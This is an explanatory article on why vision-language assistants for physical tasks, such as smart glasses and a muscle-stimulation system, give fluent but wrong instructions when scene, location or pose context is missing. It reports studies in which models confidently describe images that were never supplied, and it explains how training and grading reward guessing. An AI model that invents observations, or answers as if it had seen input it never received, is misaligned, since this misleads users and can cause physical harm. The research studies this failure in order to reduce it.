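# How missing visual, location and pose context makes multimodal language models give plausible but wrong physical-task instructions

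## How a wearable assistant turns a scene into physical instructions

A wearable assistant for physical tasks is a device, usually a pair of smart glasses, that sends camera and microphone input to an AI model and relays the model's answer to the wearer. For example, a wearer who asks aloud how to open an unfamiliar window might be told to grip the handle, turn it upwards and pull.

Context is the information about the scene, the place, the request and the wearer's body that determines which instructions are right. An assistant rarely has all of it. The camera may cut off half the object, the request may not state a goal, and a photograph from a minute ago may show a step that the wearer has since finished. Context is missing when the right answer depends on it but the model receives it cropped, vague, out of date or not at all. The model typically answers anyway by making a default assumption,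 which means it assumes the common case when the input does not settle which case holds. The instructions read well whether or not the assumption is correct, but when it is wrong, they may describe the wrong object, hand or movement.

### What the model receives

The assistant is built around a vision-language model, a language model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. In the common design, the model cuts a picture into small patches, then converts each patch and each word fragment of the prompt into a list of numbers. One network processes all the lists together and produces the reply one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it.

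Sensor data has to reach the model as images or words. A GPS reading becomes the word "Germany", and the angle of a forearm becomes a phrase. If a sensor supplies nothing, the prompt leaves out that line and the model still replies.

The camera, one of the four kinds of input that matter most for physical tasks, supplies the first-person view, which researchers call egocentric. It shows the object, the hands and their surroundings, but only what is in the frame, which depends on where the head is pointing. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of first-person assistants for step-by-step tasks, notes that current vision-language models learn mostly from footage shot by an onlooker and do worse on first-person video.

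The spoken request states the goal, often badly, because people who need this sort of help often lack the expertise to ask the right question, as Li and colleagues point out. Location, usually a country or a city, matters because the same kind of object can work differently from one region to another. The last input is pose, the current position and angle of the body's limbs and joints, which comes from motion sensors in clothing or from software that tracks the hands in the camera image. Pose matters because an instruction can suit the object but be impossible to follow, for example if it requires turning a wrist that has already turned as far as it can.

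Glasses can also record gaze, which shows what the wearer is attending to, and sound, which carries information from outside the frame. Li and colleagues reviewed systems that detect mistakes in a task and found that, beyond video, these systems used only text and gaze.

### From a spoken request to a contracting muscle

*Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that turns all four inputs into movements of the wearer's own body. It uses electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), which sends small currents through the skin to contract muscles. EMS began in rehabilitation, and human-computer interaction researchers have since published about 150 papers on it. Most of the systems in those papers run fixed programs. Affordance++ (2015), for example, stored movement sequences for six objects. One sequence shook the wearer's hand before spray painting, and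 it would also have shaken a can of cooking oil. Ho and colleagues wanted a system that composes the movements on the spot.

The wearer says the wake-up word "EMS" and then the request. Smart glasses record the speech and take a photograph, and software turns the speech into text. The system then makes three calls to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

The first call produces a tutorial, a description in ordinary prose of how to do the task. Its prompt contains the request and, "if available", the photograph, the location and the output of the previous interaction. The call goes ahead even if this extra material is missing. GPT-4.1 does most of the scene interpretation at this point, but Ho and colleagues used a separate hand tracker and object classifier to determine which hand holds the object, because language models tend to write for right-handers.

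In the second call, GPT-4.1 uses the tutorial and the wearer's pose to produce a sequence of limb movements. A motion-capture suit measures the limbs, and the glasses' camera captures the hands. A small rule-based program then describes the pose in text from the wearer's point of view, for example "palm up" if the palm faces the ceiling. The wearer's long-term preferences, such as a note that the right hand has a weak grip, can also affect the sequence.

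The third call matches each movement to entries in a list of movements that stimulation can produce. Without the list, a general model does not write commands that a stimulator can execute, with the right pulse width and amplitude. The next step uses fixed rules instead of the language model. The rules compare each command with the wearer's current pose and with joint limits (the largest angle a joint can reach in a given direction), and either adjust the command or stop it.

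Before stimulating any muscles, the system reads out a short summary, such as "I will move fingers and arm", and waits for the wearer to confirm. Ho and colleagues demonstrated it with a suit that has 80 stimulation channels, 16 on each limb and 16 on the torso. If a step needs a muscle without an electrode, the system can either speak the step aloud instead or stop the whole sequence, depending on a setting. At a checkpoint after each completed movement, the system takes a new photograph, which GPT-4.1 uses to choose the next movement.

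The first call in the chain receives the photograph, while the second and third work from text that earlier stages produced. Any detail of the scene left out of the tutorial is therefore unavailable to later calls, at least until the next checkpoint, and a mistaken detail is passed on unchanged. The chain is also slow, taking an average of 23.6 seconds to generate instructions across 12 test tasks, compared with 7.2 seconds for a single call to GPT-4.1. If the wearer shifts her grip while waiting, the photograph is out of date before the first muscle moves.

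### The pill bottle

Ho and colleagues illustrate the system with a traveller who has bought pills at a pharmacy and cannot open the bottle because its cap has an unfamiliar locking mechanism. She says only "EMS, help me", without naming the bottle or what she wants done with it. The system infers from the photograph that she is holding a closed bottle and wants it open.

The system plans to squeeze the cap and turn it. She confirms, and the current flexes her fingers and moves her wrist. At the checkpoint the cap is still on, so the system tries repeated turning, as one would with any stiff screw cap: grasp, turn clockwise, release, turn back, grasp again. This fails too, and she tells the system that the bottle did not open and asks for something different. The system starts again with the output of the failed attempt in its prompt, and its new plan is to push with the fingers and turn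 the wrist. This time the cap comes off, because it was a push-and-turn cap and the first plan had been for a squeeze-and-turn cap.

Ho and colleagues chose this bottle to show a failure, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen, but it does show where one can start. The tutorial was wrong about how the cap works, and the later stages translated that mistake faithfully. Neither the list of commands nor the joint-limit rules caught it, because stimulation can produce squeezing and turning and a hand can perform both. For their user study, Ho and colleagues deliberately included a similar error, treating a child-lock bottle as an ordinary one. They labelled it "misunderstood mechanism" and assigned it to the tutorial stage.

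A photograph of a cap still in place is evidence that the plan has not worked yet, but it is much weaker evidence about why. If the cap really were stiff, trying again with a few more turns would be sensible. The system changed its approach only after the user told it that the approach had failed.

### Why muscle commands expose the error

Suppose the same assistant had only said "twist off the cap". That instruction doesn't specify which hand to use, which way to turn the cap, or whether to press down. The listener fills in these details from habit, often correctly, so a wrong assumption by the assistant may never be noticed.

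A stimulator needs those details. In their evaluation, Ho and colleagues put every instruction into one format: the side of the body, the limb, the movement and the target angle. An entry might be "right elbow, flexion, 30 degrees", which means bend the right elbow by 30 degrees. They compare the entries with a list that an expert wrote for the same task, and count errors in side, joint and direction separately. A researcher can then tell that the system moved the correct joint on the wrong arm, which is far more useful than knowing only that the instructions were bad.

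The format doesn't record the object, the amount of force or the point in space that the hand should reach, so an instruction meant for the wrong bottle can be detected only if that bottle requires different movements. The format also doesn't show the cause of an error. "Left" where the expert wrote "right" could come from a hand outside the frame, a photograph that the model misread, or a mistake in the third call. To tell these causes apart, researchers run an ablation, an experiment that removes one part or input of a system and measures what changes.

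A wearable assistant does not need this particular chain of three calls to turn a scene into physical instructions. The project page of Ho and colleagues mentions a single end-to-end model as an alternative. That would probably be faster, but it would remove the readable intermediate tutorial, where the pill-bottle error is easiest to find. A second existing system, MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator*, sends open-ended speech and a view of the scene to a vision-language model through Anthropic's Claude API and uses the resulting commands to stimulate the fingers and wrist.

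### The same first stages in spoken and displayed guidance

Muscle stimulation remains a laboratory technique. Pedro Lopes, who supervised Ho and Nith's work, told the University of Chicago that the system is not something to wear in everyday life and is "more a superhero suit" for experiments. Assistants that speak or show text in the lens of the glasses are much closer to ordinary use. They don't need electrodes or a list of stimulation commands, but they still have to work out what an object is and how it operates from a picture and a request. The pill-bottle plan went wrong at this stage.

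In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for wearable assistants, the model receives the wearer's spoken request and first-person video in chronological order, and it must assess progress from those alone. At each turn it stays silent, gives a short, useful response, corrects a mistake or declares the task complete. It also keeps running notes on the colours, shapes and numbers of the objects it has seen and on unfinished steps. Any information about the wearer's location or posture must come from the video or speech.

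Other assistants use different inputs. *Pro²Assist* (2026) combines video, sound and motion sensors from smart glasses to track which step of a long task the wearer has reached. It describes earlier systems, including some that relied on the user to state the current step and a voice assistant, PrISM-Q&A, that recognised activities from sound and motion sensors. An assistant that uses only sound and motion may detect that chopping has stopped but not what was on the board, while one that uses only a camera may identify the food but miss that the chopping has stopped. The missing information therefore differs between products, and a list of a device's sensors is a fair first guide to the mistakes it will make.

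### Not received, misread or not known

A wrong instruction can come from three quite different faults, and they call for different repairs.

Information essential to the task may never have reached the model. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models object to flawed inputs, calls this a "missing premise". Its examples of this include an image with about 30 or 50 per cent of the visual evidence hidden or damaged, no image at all, no instruction, and an image unrelated to the question.

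The model may also have misread information it did receive. *MMErroR* (2026) tests whether models can name the type of error in a flawed piece of reasoning. One of its categories is visual perception errors, such as mistaking one object for another or getting a spatial relation wrong. Misuse of outside knowledge, such as applying the wrong physical law, is a separate category.

The remaining cause of error is a gap in the model's knowledge. A model whose training data never included a push-and-turn cap will not suggest pushing, however sharp the photograph. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), a paper on attributing the errors of vision-language models, takes its title from the familiar distinction between misreading an image and lacking knowledge.

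In practice, the hardest boundary to draw is between missing and misread information. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of small, compressed models, uses the label "prior bias" for a plausible answer that follows what is usual in such scenes, regardless of what the image shows. This is a failure of grounding, the dependence of an answer on the actual input, and it counts as a misreading because the evidence was in the picture. But that evidence can be weak, as when a label is half in shadow or a hand is at the edge of the frame, and the weaker it is, the more easily the model falls back on a default assumption. These cases are so similar to missing context that it makes sense to study the two together. Gaps in the model's knowledge are a separate problem, because extra sensors won't close them.

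The same study offers a workable rule, which is to label each failure by the one fault whose correction alone would have made the answer right. For the pill bottle, this rule excludes ignorance, because GPT-4.1 produced the push-and-turn plan on its second attempt without being told that such caps exist. Choosing between the other two faults depends on the photograph. Many push-and-turn caps have arrows or lettering on the lid. If these were legible in the picture, GPT-4.1 misread or overlooked them. If the picture showed only a smooth white cap under the wearer's fingers, the input didn't show which mechanism the cap used, so squeezing was a guess.

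## Why a model fills a gap instead of reporting it

Default assumptions are what one would expect from a system that writes likely continuations, and one line of probability theory shows why. Let x be everything in the prompt, y a possible reply, and c the fact that the prompt doesn't settle, such as the kind of cap on a bottle. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

where the sum runs over every possible case c. In words: for each case, multiply the probability of that case, given the prompt, by the probability of the reply if that case held, then add up the results. The equation is always true. Whether a trained model behaves as if it had sensible values for each term is a separate question, and only experiments can answer it.

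### Three kinds of bottle cap

Take an invented example in which 80 per cent of the bottles people ask about have a cap that twists off, 15 per cent have one that needs a push and a twist, and 5 per cent have one that needs a squeeze and a twist. The wearer's fingers cover the lid, so the photograph doesn't show the type of cap. Suppose the model gives each instruction a probability that matches how common that cap is. Software that always picks the likeliest reply will output "twist" every time and be wrong for one bottle in five. Many systems instead draw replies at random in proportion to their probability. Their advice would be right only 66.5 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05²), because some people with ordinary caps would be told to push.

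Neither method produces "I can't see the lid". The model selects that reply, like any other, according to its probability, which is close to zero for every kind of cap if training rarely paired such questions with such replies.

Now suppose the lid is in view and has the words "push down" on it. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the model reading those words on that type of cap, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose 60 per cent of push-and-twist caps have legible lettering, and the model misreads 1 per cent of the other caps as saying "push down". The products are 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 for push and twist, 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008 for twist, and 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for squeeze and twist. After rescaling, the probability of push and twist rises from 15 to 91 per cent.

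| Cap | Lid hidden by fingers | "Push down" legible | Lid in view, no lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twist | 80% | 8% | 88% |
| Push and twist | 15% | 91% | 7% |
| Squeeze and twist | 5% | under 1% | 5% |

Most push-and-twist caps in this example have lettering, so a visible lid without lettering is mild evidence for an ordinary cap, while a hidden lid is no evidence for either type. A model that treats the two pictures alike because neither contains the words "push down" will assign too high a probability to "twist" when the lid is hidden.

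The numbers also show why weak evidence so often fails to change a default assumption. "Twist" starts 80 to 15 ahead, so the answer changes only if the evidence is more than 5.3 times as likely with a push-and-twist cap as with a twist cap. Blurred marks that are three times as likely on a push-and-twist cap would still leave "twist" ahead, at 62 per cent to 35.

The traveller's pill bottle doesn't fit these made-up frequencies, because GPT-4.1 first planned to squeeze the cap. One example can't show why. A random draw sometimes gives a rare case, and the prompt also gave a clue, since a person who asks for help with a closed pill bottle probably doesn't have an ordinary screw cap. The most common case depends on everything in the prompt, including the fact that someone is asking for help.

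The wrong instruction reads as well as the right one because it is often the same sentence. "Hold the bottle and twist the cap anticlockwise" is correct for four bottles in five, and the wording is the same for the fifth. The uncertainty is about which kind of cap the bottle has. Once the first few words of the reply refer to a twist cap, the model continues with what usually follows, which is a clear and confident explanation of how to open one. The text therefore doesn't show the 20 per cent chance of error. The same thing happens when a model writes instructions for a right-handed person without any information about which hand is free.

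### Questions about images that nobody supplied

Removing the image is the plainest test of whether a model will report a gap. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study from March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues assembled 200 questions that ask about an accompanying picture, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates. They sent the questions without any picture to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants. GPT-5 then judged the replies, counting a reply as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

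On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both cited textbook features as support.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models produced mirages. When Asadi and colleagues added a type of instruction common in evaluations, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most of the models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. A developer might well add that sentence to an assistant's prompt to make it more careful. The models' consumer chat apps reported missing images more often than the programming interfaces (APIs) did, but this advantage disappeared when a line was added stating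 that the message had one attachment. This matters for wearable assistants because their software may call a model through an API, as *Human Operator* does, and may automatically state that an image is attached even when the camera has failed.

Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard tests of visual understanding, three medical and three general, with and without the images. Without them, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. That figure includes the marks that random guessing would earn. On MMMU-Pro, a set of four-option academic questions, GPT-5.1 scored 76 per cent with images and 48 per cent without, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing. The 23 points above chance came from the text of the questions, or from patterns in the test that the model had picked up in training.

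The team also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from a chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading multimodal model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. High marks on a visual test are therefore poor evidence that a model will use the picture when a task depends on it.

### The common case in the training data

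One result seems to conflict with the idea that models assume the usual case. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent medical images, 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" was among its most frequent answers, but it named diseases more often overall. These included a severe form of heart attack and melanoma, even though most moles are harmless.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the same averaging formula, with the missing image in place of the unknown cap. Training never specifies what to do when an image is absent. If the model averages over the images that its training data make likely for such a question, its answer will be close to the answer for the most likely image. People photograph and publish moles that worry them, so the most likely image in the data shows a more alarming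 mole than a person is most likely to have on their arm. Ahmed and colleagues assume this averaging and don't prove that models do it, but it accounts for the skew while keeping the basic idea.

For physical tasks, a model's default assumptions follow what people photograph and write about, which can differ from what is in most kitchens. Instructions for opening a stubborn or unusual cap are probably more common online than instructions for an ordinary one, because few people need help with an ordinary cap. It is hard to predict the direction of the bias for a given object without looking at the data.

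### Telling the model that the image is gone

If the basic account is right and a model without an image simply chooses the most likely answer given the question, then telling it that the image is missing should change little, because this adds no information about what the image contained. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on three of the tests. In one condition, they left out the images and said nothing. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with reasons.

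Accuracy fell on all three tests when the prompt asked for a guess. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better in 23 when left to assume an image, worse in five and equally well in two. So choosing the most likely answer can't fully explain this, at least in its simple form. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has a cautious way of working, which relies on obvious clues in the text, and another that proceeds as if the image were there and draws on patterns the cautious one doesn't use.

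The experiment doesn't fully support that interpretation. The formula still holds, because the extra sentence is part of x and a different prompt may produce different probabilities. The experiment also covered only one model and one wording, and asking for reasons could have affected the answers. Another result from the same study suggests a more ordinary cause. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly without images when the prompt named the test they came from, which suggests that some of the hidden patterns are specific to the tests. A question about a half-hidden bottle in someone's hand doesn't come from a published test, so assuming an image is present may help the model much less there, or not at all.

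Even so, the experiment shows that omitting an image does not have the same effect as telling the model there is none. GPT-5.1 answered differently when a sentence in the prompt said that no image was provided. An assistant's software often detects that the camera returned nothing, but unless it states this in the prompt, the model may respond as though it had received a photograph.

### Signals inside two models

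The replies alone can't show whether a model without an image forms something like a picture or just repeats a familiar answer. In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for a difference inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They ran each question with its image and again without. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like", because the image seemed to have made no difference. If the model without the image objected that it needed one, they labelled the reply with the image as properly grounded. They also reworded each question four times, so that they could compare near-identical questions about the same image whose replies got different labels.

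The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the numbers passing between a model's layers. Trained on the matched pairs, the basic probes were right up to 75 per cent of the time for Ovis and 72 per cent for Qwen, compared with 50 per cent for chance. A classifier given only the wording of the replies did worse. The models' internal processing therefore differs between the two kinds of reply, even when an image is present.

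Probes that used the change in those numbers between the runs with and without the image reached 97 per cent on radiology questions. This is less impressive than it looks, because the label also comes from comparing those two runs, which gives these probes an advantage.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come in two forms. In "textual bias", the model answers from the wording of the question and ignores visual information. In a "spurious image", it builds an internal representation of visual content that isn't there and answers from that. The evidence for the two forms is indirect. A single probe gave the clearest signal on the radiology questions, which would be expected if mirages there were mostly of one form and the other tests mixed both. GPT-5-mini classified 2,909 of the 2,969 radiology questions that produced mirages as impossible to answer without the picture. On the other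 two tests the share was between 50 and 58 per cent. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis, and they didn't alter the models' internal signals to see whether the replies changed.

If the distinction holds, it would matter for an assistant that works in stages. A model that says "twist" out of habit gives only bad advice, but if it first invents a ribbed white screw cap, it may also describe that cap in the tutorial. Later stages would then receive an invented observation along with the bad advice.

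### How training and grading favour an answer

Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the penalty for ignoring images, compared with using them perfectly, equals the information that the image adds to the question. In the bottle example, where the photograph fully determines the answer, that penalty averages 0.88 bits per bottle. If 98 per cent of caps were the twist kind and the other two kinds made up 1 per cent each, it would drop to 0.16 bits. The more predictable the answer is without the image, the less training pushes a model to use the image, even though the model needs it to identify the rare exceptions.

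Experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B support the view that training data cause much of the problem. The model received questions with a blank image, a different image of the same kind, or an image of another kind. It produced mirages in 44.7 per cent of these cases. After further training on ordinary questions, each with its correct image, the rate rose to 96.4 per cent. Every example in that training had an answer, so the model learned to answer even when the correct image was missing.

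Adding blank images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct reply, fixed the problem only for blank images. With a wrong image of the same kind, the model still produced mirages 91.6 per cent of the time. Training on all three kinds of bad image cut the overall mirage rate to 6.1 per cent, but refusals on questions with good images rose from 1.6 to 22.2 per cent. The automated judge overcounted mirages compared with human labels, so the differences between these rates are more reliable than the rates themselves.

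Grading also encourages models to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should always guess. They point out that a model that always guesses would score higher on most current tests than a similar model that admits when it is unsure. In the bottle example, "twist" earns 0.8 points on average and "I can't see the lid" earns nothing. If wrong answers lost points, guessing would still score better on average until the penalty reached four points, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. To the wearer, a squashed pill or a strained wrist may be worse than a four-point penalty reflects, but the usual scoring leaves out such harms.

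Human preferences add to this because developers commonly train models on people's ratings of replies. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Kalai and colleagues were writing about facts a model doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday, not about missing photographs, but the incentive to guess is the same if the test gives no marks for saying that something is missing.

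### Whether newer models report missing images more often

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the company removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and counted how often its models still tried to answer. GPT-5.1 did so 34.1 per cent of the time and its successor, GPT-5.2, 54 per cent. When the prompt also required a strict format, such as a single integer, the figures were 34.3 and 88.8 per cent. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.2 putting the formatting instruction ahead of declining to answer. In real use, GPT-5.2 misled users less often than GPT-5.1, so an overall improvement in honesty can hide a decline in how often a model declines to answer when an image is missing.

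The strict-format result is the most relevant to muscle stimulation. The final output of Ho and colleagues' system must be entries from a fixed list of movements, which has no natural place for "I can't see the cap". Nobody has tested whether GPT-4.1 or a newer model guesses more in that setting, but the CharXiv figures give a reason to expect it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on health questions. GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2, which made it more precise when the context was complete and weaker when some of it might be missing.

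*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with black or unrelated images. It reports mirages as a share of all questions, including the quarter that had the right image. As a share of only the questions with a black or unrelated image, the rates are about 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 92 per cent for Kimi-K3 and 97 per cent for GPT-5.4. These rates are probably too high, because the judge looked only for expressions of uncertainty and would have counted an accurate description of the wrong picture as a mirage.

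When the prompt instead told the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 15 per cent of the bad images, Kimi-K3 16 per cent and GPT-5.4 24 per cent. The two measurements aren't quite comparable, but the difference is too large to dismiss. These models can usually detect that a picture doesn't fit the question, but by default they don't report it. Weaker models improved much less with the same prompt. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision still accepted about four in five bad images, which suggests that it can't detect the mismatch.

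Larger model size also seems to lower the mirage rate. Ahmed and colleagues found rates of 45.0, 38.6 and 28.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

Developers have begun to work on the problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude models, describes a set of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is better than earlier models at filling routine gaps from context and at asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. This is the right aim for a wearable assistant, although deciding which gaps are routine is difficult.

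### From no image to half an image

All these experiments used images that were missing, black or wrong. A head-mounted camera more often captures the right scene with the important part cut off, and a model may not treat this like an empty input. Having the correct objects in view might improve the model's guesses, but it might also make the gap harder to notice, because the picture clearly relates to the question.

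Two results from Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the second possibility deserves attention. After their full training method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages on 0.4 per cent of blank images but on 24.4 per cent of wrong images of the same kind as the right one. A cropped photograph resembles the right one even more closely. But when they gradually blurred good images, the rate at which a model trained to decline did so rose from 22 to 75 per cent, so a model can learn to respond to a partial loss of evidence. The untrained model showed the opposite pattern, with more mirages on blank images than on wrong ones, so results for one kind of gap may not predict results for another.

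None of these studies tested physical guidance, either. The models answered questions about X-rays, charts and documents, often by choosing from a list, and nobody acted on the answers. The researchers also didn't remove a location or a pose from the prompt. That gap may be harder to detect than a black image, because a prompt without a location or pose still looks complete.

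## Missing visual context: cropped scenes and lost task progress

Ho and colleagues ran their muscle-stimulation system, with GPT-4.1 as the language model, on two versions of a photograph of a hand holding a spray can. One was a tight crop of the can and the hand, and the other was the full first-person view, which also contained a cooking pan. The system produced an instruction to shake the can when given the crop, but not when given the full view. Leaving it out was correct because cooking spray doesn't need shaking.

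GPT-4.1 almost certainly recognised the spray can in the crop as well as in the full view, since people shake few other objects. But the crop didn't make clear what the can was being used for, and the two uses need different movements from the wearer. Ho and colleagues wrote out the correct movements for each job: three for spraying paint, involving the index finger and the wrist, and one for spraying oil, a bend of the index finger.

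The pan is evidence of what the can is used for, like the lettering on the bottle cap in the earlier example, but this evidence can be misleading. Someone touching up a kitchen cupboard might also have a pan in view, and the wider picture would then lead the model to leave out the instruction to shake the can, which the paint needs.

Ho and colleagues offer the comparison as an illustration, with one output for each picture. Replies can vary between runs, so only repeated runs would show how often the pan changes the instruction.

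### How a camera loses part of the scene

Cropping is one of several ways a head-mounted camera loses context. In their survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) describe how objects leave the frame and return as attention shifts, while the hands tend to cover the most informative part of the picture. Head movements also blur the picture. The survey cites a study in which stabilising the video around the hands improved recognition of key steps by 17 per cent.

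Each kind of loss leads to a different kind of wrong instruction. In the table below, the first row is the spray-can case and the others are invented examples.

| What happens to the picture | What the model can't tell | A likely wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow view: the pan is outside the frame | Whether the can holds paint or oil | "Shake the can" |
| Occlusion: fingers cover the lid | Whether the cap has "push down" on it | "Twist the cap" |
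| Blur: the head turns during the exposure | Whether the oven dial is at 130 or 180 | "The oven is hot enough, put the tray in" |
| Single still: a hand holds a lid just above a jar | Whether the lid is coming off or going on | "Now lift the lid away" |
| Old frame: the wearer has moved since | Whether the cap is already off | "Turn the cap again" |

Blur and occlusion leave visible signs, so a model could in principle report them. One of the models in the earlier experiments learned to decline more often as its pictures grew blurrier. But a cropped picture or an old frame can look like a good photograph. A sharp picture of a closed bottle doesn't show that it was taken 20 seconds ago, so the model can take the picture's age into account only if the assistant's software puts the time in the prompt.

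The lid and the jar show a weakness that a better camera wouldn't fix. "Take" and "put" can look identical in a still image because they differ in movement. Zamani and Ziaeetabar conclude that current models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions, and that swapping a single verb in a description can mislead even large models built for first-person video.

### Task progress is spread over time

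Some facts about a task aren't visible in the current picture. A bowl of sauce looks much the same before and after someone stirs in salt, and only a frame from the right moment shows the salt going in. The visual context for task progress (which steps the wearer has finished, skipped or got wrong) is therefore spread over time, and a model can lack it even when the latest photograph is sharp, complete and up to date.

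*Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) tested how well a model can track a task from a still picture. Chen trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on cooking videos to judge every five seconds whether the current step was complete and whether the cook had made a mistake. With normal video, the model confirmed 47.2 per cent of the correctly performed steps within 15 seconds of their end. When Chen replaced every frame with a copy of the latest one, the figure fell to 0.7 per cent. Shuffling the frames lowered it by only 10 points, so the model depended much more on having the earlier frames than on having them in order. Part of the drop with frozen video may have occurred because such video is an unusual input for a model trained on moving video.

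An assistant can't keep every frame, so it usually combines recent video with a written record of what came before. In *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026), for example, the system receives the current stretch of video at one frame per second, a list of the task's instructions and its own earlier predictions. A record like this takes little memory, but if the system misjudges how far the task has progressed, that error stays in the record.

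### The steak sauce at Meta Connect

In a public demonstration in September 2025, an AI assistant misjudged how far a user had got in a task. At its Connect conference, Meta was showing Live AI, a smart-glasses mode that continuously streams what the wearer sees to the company's assistant. The wearer, chef Jack Mancuso, wanted help with a Korean-inspired steak sauce. According to the transcript in Mediaite's *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Live Demo Implodes During Keynote at Meta Conference*, the assistant first complimented his "setup" of soy sauce and other ingredients. It then began to list what the sauce could contain, and Mancuso interrupted to ask what he should do first.

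Mancuso got no answer for about five seconds and asked again. The assistant replied, "You've already combined the base ingredients," and told him to grate a pear. TweakTown reported that he was looking at an empty bowl and a table full of ingredients. He asked once more and got nearly the same reply, then suggested that the Wi-Fi was at fault.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, later gave a different cause. He said the words "Hey Meta, start Live AI" had started Live AI on every pair of the glasses in the building. Meta had routed the building's Live AI traffic to a development server to isolate the demonstration, and the glasses overloaded it. TechRadar reported that the rehearsal had gone smoothly with far fewer glasses present.

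An overloaded server could explain slow replies and lost video, but not why the assistant named that particular step. UploadVR made this point in *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025) and guessed that either the failing server returned stored replies from the rehearsal or Meta had partly faked the demonstration. The transcript also fits two explanations that are more ordinary. The model may have stopped receiving new frames and inferred from the request for the next step that the earlier steps were done. Or the list of ingredients that Mancuso interrupted may have stayed in the conversation's history, where the model treated it as a step he had carried out. Bosworth's account doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

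Mancuso's question, as well as the video, was evidence of his progress. He asked three times what to do first, so he had probably not started. Unless the reply was stored, the model had that question in its input and still answered as though the sauce were half made.

### GuideMe: following a task through video

One demonstration can't show how often assistants lose their place in a task. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tests how well they keep track of it. Its 2,458 videos total 223.7 hours and cover cooking, handling objects, everyday tasks and fitness. Liu and colleagues reserve 473 of the videos for testing.

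The model receives one request at the start, for example to talk the user through making a microwave mug pizza and point out any mistakes. After that, it must decide when to speak. At each query, it receives the last 60 seconds of video and the text of all the assistant's earlier messages. It outputs either the word "Silent" or a message, which may give the next instruction, confirm that a step is complete, or describe a mistake and how to fix it. Half of the queries are meant to fall at moments when the reference dialogue contains a message, and half when it doesn't.

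Two of the scores matter here. The alignment score, which Liu and colleagues call soft F1, measures how well the model's messages match those in the reference dialogue. Software pairs the messages by meaning and timing, and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. If S is the sum of those similarities, then

precision = S / number of messages the model produced

recall = S / number of messages in the reference

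alignment score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference has ten messages and the model produces eight, six of which match reference messages with a similarity of 0.7 each. S is 4.2, precision is 0.525, recall is 0.42 and the alignment score is 0.47, or 47 on the 0-to-100 scale that Liu and colleagues use. Extra or missing messages lower the score.

The overall score is the average across all queries. A model scores 100 for staying silent at the right moment and 0 for sending an unneeded message or missing a needed one. For a message sent at the right moment, it scores between 0 and 100, depending on how another language model grades the content.

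Gemini 3 Pro had an alignment score of 42.0 on ordinary instructions, 33.8 on pointing out errors and 34.3 on corrections. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored higher but showed the same pattern, with 49.6, 41.9 and 42.7. One would expect this pattern from models that rely on default assumptions. A model can often predict the next instruction from the recipe and the messages so far, without looking much at the video. But a mistake is a departure from the recipe, so the model has to find it in the video.

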